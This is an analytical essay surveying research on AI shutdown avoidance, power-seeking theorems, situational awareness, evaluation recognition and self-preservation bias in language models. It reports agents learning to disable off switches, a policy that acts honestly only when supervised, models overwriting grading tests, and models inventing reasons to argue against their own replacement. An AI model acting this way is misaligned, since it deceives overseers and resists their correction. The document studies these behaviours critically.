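"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions. Whether the agent learns to avoid overrides depends on one term in its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both move the estimated value of an action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Q-learning bases that next value on the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if an operator forced it.

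The proof uses an example in which an agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step along a path where an override sometimes forces an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, these options are worth 1.8 and 2 if no override occurs. If overrides occur at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still estimates the second option at 2 and keeps taking that path, whereas Sarsa learns to prefer the first. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible too if its update is changed slightly to use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

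These proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the override sometimes fails during learning, so that the agent keeps exploring. They therefore apply to interruptions after which the robot resumes work, and have little bearing on permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an ideal learner that can handle any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist being stopped. It does show that such resistance isn't inevitable, but not which learning rules developers will choose.

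In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a small game. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point at every step. The way to the goal leads through a square that, half the time, holds the agent until the run ends at 100 steps. A detour takes the agent over a button that disables this interruption. If the direct way takes 8 steps and the detour 12, pressing the button earns 38 points. Leaving it alone earns 42 half the time and −100 the other half, or −29 on average. The experimenters also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that counted only uninterrupted runs. An agent that leaves the button alone does slightly better on that score.

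Leike and colleagues trained two learners for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. Pressing the button made a difference of only 4 points in the plotted scores, so a reader who looked only at the scores could easily miss it.

Rainbow's indifference depended on which action it learned from. During an interruption, the agent would choose "left" but the game would execute "up", which kept it in place. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from "up". Otherwise it would have learned that "left" often fails on that square, which would have made the button worth pressing. So whether a learner comes to disable its off switch can depend on which action the code records, with no difference in what the learner represents about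 itself.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the task with four learners and added two more tasks. In a whisky game, drinking earns the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. In a game with a supervisor, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and either way it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward.

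| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw in both places |
| Sarsa, learning from its own choice of action | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw in both places |
| Sarsa, learning from the executed action | Yes | No | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Exploits the flaw only in reality |

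Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether a learner evaluates the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or the best policy it could follow, as Q-learning does. The second row of the table shows that this was wrong, since that version of Sarsa evaluates its own policy and still leaves the switch alone. The difference depends on whether the learner's calculation includes the effects of the override. But a learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own control, as the whisky game shows.

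The evolution strategy in the last row is most like the bacteria. It varies a policy at random, scores each variant by its total reward, and moves towards the variants that did well. In the supervisor game, honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the agent and deducts 3 points. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy arrived at a policy that works honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

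Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until misbehaving is safe. But the game has only three states, so the policy consists of three choices. It contains no belief about a supervisor and no intention to deceive her. She influenced the policy only because variants she caught scored badly.

These experiments are from an earlier period of AI research. The networks in the 2017 study had only two hidden layers of 100 units, and each learned one small grid at a time. But the experiments show that a system can avoid an off switch, and even appear to deceive an overseer, without any self-knowledge. Tests in which large language models interfere with a shutdown are harder to interpret, because those models were trained on a lot of text about shutdown.

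### From optimal policies to trained ones

The original power-seeking theorem concerns optimal policies, which training rarely finds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing some setting of the rule switches its choice from the first set to the second.

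One of the paper's examples involves no rewards. A rule takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so five settings lead to B for each one that leads to A. If A is shutting down and B is staying on, a system that follows this rule usually stays on, although it pursues nothing. A rule that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

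A training procedure can be such a rule, with the engineer's choice of reward as its setting. If the procedure can steer an agent towards many different outcomes, and most of those outcomes require the agent to keep running, then most settings produce an agent that keeps running. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner applies the idea to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and warns that highly retargetable training may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. This argument models selection better than the original theorem because it no longer assumes that training finds the best policy, but it still gives every setting equal weight when it refers to "most" settings.

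In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which goals an agent could still have after training has ruled some out. They assume that the agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function, and they define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

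Now the agent arrives somewhere new, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. Training doesn't determine the rewards of these states, so rearranging them always produces another goal compatible with training. In Krakovna and Kramar's version, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, on entry, whereas in the original theorem it keeps receiving that reward. If shutdown is best under some goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown no longer best, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. With n such states, each goal that makes shutdown best has n counterparts that make staying on better, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or ten in eleven when there are ten such states.

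A state counts towards n only if the agent values the future enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever counts if it is at most 22 steps away. With a factor of 0.5, such a state counts only if the agent can reach it in one step.

Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying, but their result depends mostly on a few of them. One is that rewards are never negative, since an agent that loses points at every step may do best by stopping. Another is that training picks a goal from the compatible set at random, with equal chances. Their own CoinRun example is evidence against this second assumption. A goal drawn at random would assign unrelated values to each new arrangement of a level, but the CoinRun agent carried over a rule that had worked before, running to the end. Thorstad's objection to counting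 permutations therefore still applies, though only to the situations that training left open. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an argument for existential risk has to show that agents resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. A result about new situations in general doesn't establish this, because the catastrophe would also set back many of the goals an agent might have.

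The theorem also involves more than selection. It assumes that the agent chooses the best action for its goal in a place it has never been, which requires some way to predict where the new actions lead. Training would select the goal, and the agent would then avoid shutdown by planning. That planning could still be as simple as that of the robot with the beam in its model.

### Stumbling on a trick and foreseeing it

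Steven Byrnes wrote in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that self-preservation seemed "completely out of the question" for a system that doesn't know it is a calculation running on physical hardware. A critic replied that evolution knows nothing about itself either, yet it keeps itself going, acquires resources and becomes more efficient. He thought one could say much the same of financial markets.

Byrnes answered by distinguishing two levels of optimization. At Level 1, where he put bacteria, an action with good consequences happens no more often than chance at first, but tends to recur once the system has stumbled on it. At Level 2, the system takes the action more often than chance from the start because it uses foresight and planning, as people do. Byrnes accepted that Level 1 can always operate through real-world causes, whether or not a program has a model of the world. That concession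 effectively gives up his original claim about self-preservation, since a system can stay on by stumbling on a way to do so. He continued to hold that only Level 2 is unusually dangerous, because a plan such as taking over a building and its power supply has too many steps to expect a program to hit on them all by accident.

The critic then imagined a program that tries to fill its memory with zeros. It knows only how to read and write memory. Once its own memory is full, it keeps trying things and happens on a security flaw that lets it write to other programs' memory. Next it happens on the network, where certain messages bring back replies full of zeros and overwhelm other computers. A few steps later it is producing enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The critic admitted that the story needs a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution also works on simple principles and has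 produced very complex results.

How much luck a system needs depends on whether the intermediate steps improve its score. Suppose a harmful trick takes ten particular actions in a row, each chosen from a hundred options. If only the complete sequence improves the score, a random attempt has a 1 in 10^20 chance of success. If each correct action improves the score a little and the system keeps what worked, each takes about a hundred tries and the whole sequence about a thousand. The critic's story is persuasive up to the network attack, because more memory and more replies bring more zeros right away. He gives no such reason for the step from network traffic to lethal radiation.

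The critic also recalled a program that beat its competitors by using up the memory they needed. He was probably thinking of a case in Joel Lehman and colleagues' *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs. Students in a university course had their programs play five-in-a-row against each other on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to place a piece absurdly far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game. The winner received board positions and produced moves, and had no information about any program's memory. This is a real case of a system exhausting other systems' resources at Level 1, though it took only one move.

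Markets are a weaker example because, as another commenter pointed out, they contain agents who pursue their own goals, so a market's success may depend a lot on foresight. Bacteria don't raise this problem, and the deaths caused by antibiotic-resistant infections show that Level 1 can be dangerous. Byrnes said he had "great respect for bacteria" but thought this kind of process much easier to keep under control. That seems right when people can watch the trials and stop them, but it is less reassuring when the trials are fast and numerous or nobody recognizes them as trials.

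Another commenter described a case of the last kind, in which many projects each have a program that only makes predictions. Some programs happen to be biased in ways that make their owners less likely to cancel them. Years later, the surviving programs will tend to have such biases, though none has ever registered a consequence of its own output. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the cameras they like into later models, a form of optimization that worries nobody. The comparison works if owners keep programs for their accuracy, but if they keep the ones that flatter them, selection could produce an oracle that is good at staying in use.

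### How far a selected habit extends

A habit produced by selection is reliable only in conditions like those in which it scored well. Leike and colleagues tested this with a game in which the agent has to cross a room without stepping into lava. Two learners, Rainbow and A2C, mastered the training layout. When the layout changed, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, in a game where reaching the goal earns 50. Some agents ran straight at the lava. They had avoided it for most of a million steps, but their learning was evidently tied to particular squares. An agent that presses the button in the off-switch game could fail in the same way if somebody moved the button.

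An agent trained in thousands of buildings with many kinds of switches may well avoid a new switch, because it has become sensitive to features that switches share. Selection can also produce a general ability to plan, and a planner can avoid a switch unlike any it has met if it can predict what the switch does.

None of this gives a system any use for a general statement about agents. Suppose an engineer stores a proof of the power-seeking theorem on the warehouse robot's disk, along with a notice that an operator will shut down every robot that hasn't reported by noon. The robot's table changes only when a move is followed by a reward, so neither file changes it. After enough days, the robot might report by chance and learn to keep doing it, but it would learn this just as quickly without the files. The files could affect its behavior on the first day only if training had rewarded it for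 reading general statements and acting on them in new cases.

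## Do language models apply what they read about AI systems to themselves?

The files on the warehouse robot's disk made no difference because its training never rewarded it for using text. A large language model, by contrast, learns almost entirely from text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. The documents include papers on how companies test such models, news about models that companies have withdrawn, and arguments that machines will resist shutdown. A model could use this material to predict text about AI without treating any of it as information about itself.

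### What situational awareness adds to knowledge about AI

Such a model would lack situational awareness, a concept that Ajeya Cotra and, separately, Richard Ngo and colleagues described in 2022. Under the definition that Berglund and colleagues based on this work, a model is situationally aware only if it connects what it knows about AI models to its own outputs.

Predicting text doesn't obviously require a model to connect what it reads about AI systems to itself. Suppose a news article begins "The company will retire its oldest model on". The best guess at the next word depends on the company and the style of the article. It is the same whether or not the model making the guess is the oldest one, so learning which model it is wouldn't improve its training score. Berglund and colleagues still thought that self-locating knowledge might emerge in pretraining. As a model represents earlier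 models, their makers and their hardware in more detail, it might come to represent its own place among them, simply because that makes the representation more accurate. They added that this might even improve prediction in some cases.

During assistant training, human raters reward a model for telling users that it is a language model, that its knowledge stops at a certain date, and that it can't see their screens, because this makes its answers better. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that this stage is a very small part of training, so it is unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires there. The sentence "I am an AI model" is weak evidence by itself, since a tape recorder could play it. Better evidence would be a model that classifies itself as an AI and then acts on other things it has learned about AI models.

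In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith gave two reasons to expect situational awareness by default in advanced systems that do real work while connected to the internet. Situational awareness would help them do the work, and they would come across the information they need to develop it. Both reasons seem good for an assistant that manages somebody's files, because it has to know which actions it can take and what they will affect. They don't apply to a system that sees only chess positions. Even for the assistant, they show that it will probably know about its situation, but not what it will do with that knowledge.

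### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether a language model can behave like an AI system it has only read about. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of whatever country the question mentions. They trained models on documents that described the chatbots but contained no examples of them answering questions. The test prompt then named a chatbot and gave it a question, such as what the weather was like. The prompt for Pangolin was in English and didn't mention German, so a model could pass only by using what it had learned from the documents. It also had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. Using facts learned in training that the current prompt does not state is called out-of-context reasoning.

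After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%. It had scored 2% before, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples for other chatbots, without the paraphrases, did not help. With both paraphrases and examples, larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA family.

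A score of 17% is still low, since a model that performed one of the seven tasks perfectly and failed the other six would get 14%. Even the smallest models learned to say what each chatbot does when asked in unfamiliar words, but they were much worse at behaving that way themselves. So models of that period, at least, could state a fact about an AI system without reliably acting on it.

In a harder version, the models had to combine facts from separate documents. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt asked for a reply from Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%. Berglund and colleagues also noticed that the models learned facts in only one direction. A model trained on a sentence stating that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville did not supply his name when prompted for the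 mayor's name. A model with this weakness might know a good deal about a system by name and still fail to recognise it from a description.

In all these tests, the prompt indicates which chatbot's reply the model should write. The prompt therefore supplies one of the premises a system would need to apply the power-seeking theorem to itself, which is the premise about which agent it is. Similarly, an actor cast as Hamlet who has read that Hamlet is a Dane can play him as a Dane without concluding that he himself is Hamlet. The experiment shows that models can behave as a description says a chatbot behaves, but it doesn't test whether a model would ever work out that a description is about itself.

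Such a description can also work together with selection. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA models to write film reviews under the name Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone, plus 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 training steps, models that had read the documents about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16. Models that had read the same documents except those about Pangolin never discovered the German bonus and levelled off at 0.94. After this training, the first group tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had led them to try German, but the habit no longer depended on it once the reward had reinforced it.

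### When the documents are about real AI systems

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude, the family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. One set of documents described a Claude that often reward hacks, meaning that it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and the other described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking, and both used words such as "reward" about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models should come from what the documents claimed about Claude.

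In the largest model from an internal series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. The reasoning the models wrote before answering changed more. In that same model, explicit reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set, and larger models showed larger increases. It also rose to 2.2% with the second set, partly because some of those documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward.

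The worst behaviour was rare. Hu and colleagues gave a smaller model programming problems along with the flawed code that would grade its answers. After training on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude and some minimal further training, the model tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. Realistic assistant training then reduced the rate to about zero. Some milder effects remained, including a greater tendency to agree with a user's politics. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and say the large volume of documents is a key limitation.

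Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the same kind of effect from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and explain why they rejected the alternative. The AI systems act badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

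The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The bad action would help with a wide range of aims, for example by preserving the system, gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. One group of questions came from articles and the other from textbooks. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents to match only the article questions. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last two columns cover only the article questions, after identical assistant training.

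| Text about AI in training | Articles | Textbooks | After assistant training | The same, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 | 35 | 41 |
| Nearly all removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 31 |
| Stories of bad conduct added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 27 |
| Stories of bad conduct added only in the last 9% | 67 | 60 | 45 | 47 |
| Stories of good conduct added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 12 |

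Text about AI clearly changed the models' choices, and documents about good conduct had by far the largest effect. The evidence for an effect from documents about bad conduct is more mixed. Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% moved the model from near chance to chance, and the textbook questions show no rise. Adding such documents late in training pushed the models well past 50% on both groups of questions. Yet after assistant training, the model given documents about bad conduct throughout did better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

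The prompts for the first two columns began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence. As with Pangolin, the experimenters told the model what it was, but here they gave it a kind of system instead of a name. Tice and colleagues say that the test measures a model's predictions of how an "AI assistant" character will behave. If a system acts by predicting what such a character would do, changing those predictions may be enough to change its conduct, even if it has no beliefs about itself.

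The last two columns give a rough idea of the label's effect. Telling the model trained on ordinary text that it was an AI assistant raised its bad choices by 6 points (the standard errors are about 2), and by nearly 10 on the textbook questions. The model that had read almost nothing about AI hardly changed. We would expect this if the label makes a model apply what it has read about AI. But the label made no difference to the model that had read stories of bad conduct throughout, and it reduced bad choices in three public models that Tice and colleagues tested for comparison. Many of the questions also make clear that the agent is an AI, for example by asking how it would design its successor, so the condition without the label isn't really neutral.

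The study has other limits, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The models were small, each mixture had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The findings still fit those of Hu and colleagues, who used a different design and observed longer responses.

A search found no experiment that trained a model on instrumental-convergence arguments or a power-seeking theorem and then measured its conduct. The experiments with documents about bad conduct come closest, since those documents combine self-serving actions with reasons for them. But a story about what an AI did gives a model a pattern to copy as well as an argument to follow. To separate the two, an experimenter could give some models only the general argument and others only the stories, then test both groups with and without telling them that they can be shut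 down. If the argument alone changed conduct, and only in models told they could be shut down, this would be good evidence that the models were applying it to themselves.

### Can a model describe itself?

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. According to TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* page, the questions test whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, tell a test from real use and follow instructions that require self-knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored 85% on a short version, so the dataset is now mostly of historical interest. A model can also answer some questions of this kind by repeating what its makers taught it to say about itself.

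Jan Betley and colleagues found a way around this problem in 2025 by giving models traits that nobody had described to them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another of their cases, in which a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

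Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on publicly available models. After a very small adjustment to a single layer, the models described themselves correctly in 100% of responses about risk and 85% of responses about code. In a third task, the models learned to steer the other person into saying a secret word, and 56% or 66% of their responses showed awareness of this aim, depending on the word.

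Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state. If the addition pushes the network towards the idea of risk, the network might choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" to a question about its preferences without consulting any description of itself. The sample questions they print are all about the model, so they can't rule out this explanation. A question about another agent's preferences would help, because a general push towards "risk" should affect that answer too.

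Their other results suggest that the answers don't come from a single self-description. The additions for risk and for code pointed in almost unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues used one in place of the other, only 10% to 22% of responses counted as self-aware. They conclude that models may have separate personas for separate contexts rather than one unified awareness.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a stronger interpretation of Betley and colleagues' findings, that the models must have used privileged access to their own internals. It also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make decisions using random weights for different considerations. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, which a general tendency towards one idea wouldn't easily explain. Felix Binder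 and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour.

More recent work is less encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions whose answers an experimenter can check, such as whether a certain change to a prompt would change the model's final answer. Current models had some skill at this but made systematic mistakes on simple questions. Further training improved their overall scores, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that the improvement came from access to the model's own decision process.

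An accurate self-description may be useful for self-location however it arises. An amnesiac could recognise himself in a newspaper report by a scar, whether he can feel the scar or has only seen it in a mirror. Similarly, a model that can report that it writes insecure code could match that description to a document about a model that does. These descriptions can also stay up to date. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models made harmful by narrow training described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions moved back after corrective training. The effect was strong in models trained on harmful trivia answers and weaker in those trained on insecure code.

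### Recognising a test

A model's situation changes from one conversation to the next, so it can't learn in advance whether the present one is a test and has to infer this from clues. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

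How useful this is to a model depends on how common tests are. A model that flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations has an AUROC of 0.8. If half of its conversations are tests, a flagged conversation has an 80% chance of being a test. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, the chance is only 0.4%. The model therefore also has to estimate how common tests are, much as the robot had to estimate the chance that it was Unit 7.

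Models in the benchmark are also explicitly prompted to classify finished transcripts, which a model could do without ever considering whether its own conversation is a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, and they list unprompted recognition as an open problem. They also warn that part of the score may reflect clues unrelated to testing. In real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like other models judged the conversation to be.

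Another way to study recognition is to count the remarks that models make about being in a test while they work. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. For 2026 models, the available comparisons mostly point upwards:

- *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on Claude Mythos Preview, puts the increase in such remarks over Claude Opus 4.6 at about 30%.
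- Claude Opus 4.8 made more of them than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the report that Anthropic published with the model. Results from the testing tool Petri pointed the other way, but Anthropic seemed confident that they were wrong.
- In its own report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of awareness significant and "not always verbalized".
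- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gives the rate of such remarks as "significantly higher than in prior models".

Counts of remarks are hard to compare between models. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's explanation was that the model refused more requests and worded its refusals differently, while its reasoning about tests changed less. Counts also miss unspoken recognition, which may be common.

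A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two recent findings. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, doing so has little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. In an earlier experiment, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which showed that recognition can affect behaviour.

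These findings don't make it harmless for a model to recognise an evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This was a reason to decline even if the evaluator didn't believe the model was gaming the test, because if its good behaviour might depend on being tested, the results are too little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

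### Does better reasoning lead to self-location?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reasoning Trap* that progress in logical reasoning will itself make models situationally aware, because rules of inference work the same way whatever the subject. A model that gets better at deduction in medicine therefore also gets better at deducing facts about itself, and no general method can improve the first ability while provably leaving the second unchanged.

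A language model could draw conclusions about its own situation by deduction, induction or abduction. By deduction, a model that knows safety tests escalate from mild to sensitive questions, and sees its current conversation doing the same, could conclude that it is probably in a test. By induction, it could notice patterns in how different users question it. By abduction, it could conclude that it is a language model because that best explains why it has a knowledge cutoff and no memory of earlier conversations.

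*The Reasoning Trap* is right in its central point about rules of inference, but its argument assumes part of what it needs to explain, because the theorem applies to a system that already has some premises about itself. One of the sample deductions starts from "I consistently produce preference aligned outputs". A better reasoner can draw more conclusions from that premise. If it had only the premise that a certain model produces such outputs, it could draw more conclusions about that model, but no rule of deduction would tell it that the model was itself, just as better logic wouldn't have told Perry's shopper that he was the one spilling the sugar.

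Abduction is the most promising of the three routes, because a reasoner can use it to propose an identity that the premises don't contain. The amnesiac's thought that he may be the man in the newspaper is a guess of this kind, and a better reasoner would probably make such guesses more often and judge them better. But the reasoner has to start from evidence that it already treats as its own, such as text that it recognises as its own output, so Sahoo and colleagues' argument explains how self-knowledge grows more convincingly than where it comes from. Assistant training seems to give current language models enough of this evidence to start from, and Sahoo and colleagues say that frontier models already reliably recognise that they are AI systems.

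Sahoo and colleagues also claim that balanced progress in all three kinds of reasoning is disproportionately dangerous, because the gains multiply. In their formula, the rise in situational awareness is proportional to (1 + D)(1 + I)(1 + A) − 1, where D, I and A are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction. If each improves by 10%, this comes to 0.33, compared with 0.30 if one improves by 30% and the others stay the same. The difference is large only when the improvements are large. If each doubles, the formula gives 7, compared with 3 for the same total improvement in one of them. They assume this formula and don't derive it from measurements.

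*The Reasoning Trap* arranges situational awareness in five levels, and the step from the third to the fourth matters most for shutdown. At the third level, a system understands how its developers trained it. At the fourth, it reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future. Sahoo and colleagues say the system can purely deduce, from what it has already established, that if test results decide whether it stays in use, and staying in use is instrumentally valuable, then its best strategy is to satisfy the testers. But the earlier levels cover only what the system is, what setting it is in and how it was made, which doesn't establish that staying in use is valuable to it. A system could know all of that and have no aim that its replacement would frustrate.

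## Does a language model act differently when the system at stake is itself?

Suppose a company has to decide whether to replace its current AI system with a newer one that scores slightly better. An experimenter can give a language model this decision twice, telling it once that it is the current system and once that it is the newer one. Only the identity the model is given differs between the two versions, so the scores can't explain a change in its verdict. The experiment tests what a model does once the prompt has told it which system it is, as the prompt did for the models that answered as Pangolin, not whether it could work this out by itself.

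A changed verdict, or any other case in which a model seems to protect itself, has at least three possible explanations. The model may have some aim, infer that shutdown would prevent it from achieving that aim, and so favour whatever avoids shutdown. It may be imitating its training text, which is full of people and fictional machines who fight for their lives and jobs. Or, because training rewards models for finishing what they start, it may treat a shutdown as another obstacle to completing its task, like a missing file.

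These explanations lead to different predictions. A model that reasons from the aim of finishing a task has no reason to resist once the task is done, or if another system will finish it equally well. A model that imitates should react to how the scene is written, such as whether the other system is described as a rival or a successor, even when this doesn't affect its aim. A model that merely continues what it is already doing should show no bias when there is no work to interrupt.

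### The same upgrade from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 decisions of this kind. Each decision listed the two systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the newcomer's average score was higher by up to 5 percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which a model favours its own side in both roles. A model choosing at random would score 25%.

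| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning (xAI) | 78% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% |

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. General ability made little difference. Grok 4 Fast and Mistral-Nemo had almost the same rate, although Grok gets 86% on a test of graduate-level science questions and Mistral-Nemo gets 35%. The bias was strongest when the newcomer was only slightly better. Models in the role of the current system often cited integration costs or proven reliability, which the prompt had not mentioned. One model noted in its reasoning that the newcomer was better on all four tests, then planned to mention stability and integration costs "to argue for retention".

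Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the same upgrades as outside evaluators. When gpt-oss-20b played the newcomer, it agreed with its own neutral verdict in 81% of cases. When it played the current system, it agreed in 51%, no better than chance. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were about 80% and just over 20%. The models were therefore inconsistent mainly when they played the system facing replacement.

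The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of the model's role, because the two roles use separate sets of prompts whose wording differs in ways that could matter. Some prompts for the current system include the question of whether the company should "fight to retain it", and in one prompt for the newcomer the model is described as state-of-the-art. Varying the phrasing within each set limits the influence of any single sentence, but it does not correct for a difference in tone between the sets.

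Some small models failed to work out that "your system" referred to them. They treated the question as a comparison between two other systems, and their verdicts stayed close to the neutral ones. Migliarini and colleagues left these models out of the main results, but they are useful evidence about self-location, because they had the same scores and the same threat of replacement and showed little bias. (They were also weaker models in general, so this is not a clean comparison.)

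Persistence at a task explains little here, because no task is left unfinished. Reasoning from an aim doesn't fit well either. The prompts give the model a job, such as payroll or helping programmers, and the newcomer does it better, so a system that cared only about the job should recommend its own replacement. In a further version, the current system was as capable as the newcomer but more likely to write insecure code. The self-preservation rate rose in three of the six models and fell in the other three, but stayed above 30% in all of them. A model that valued its own continuation for its own sake might give these verdicts, but a warning that the losing system would be shut down for good barely changed the rate for Qwen3-30B-Instruct (from 77% to 78%) and lowered it slightly for gpt-oss-20b (from 55% to 51%).

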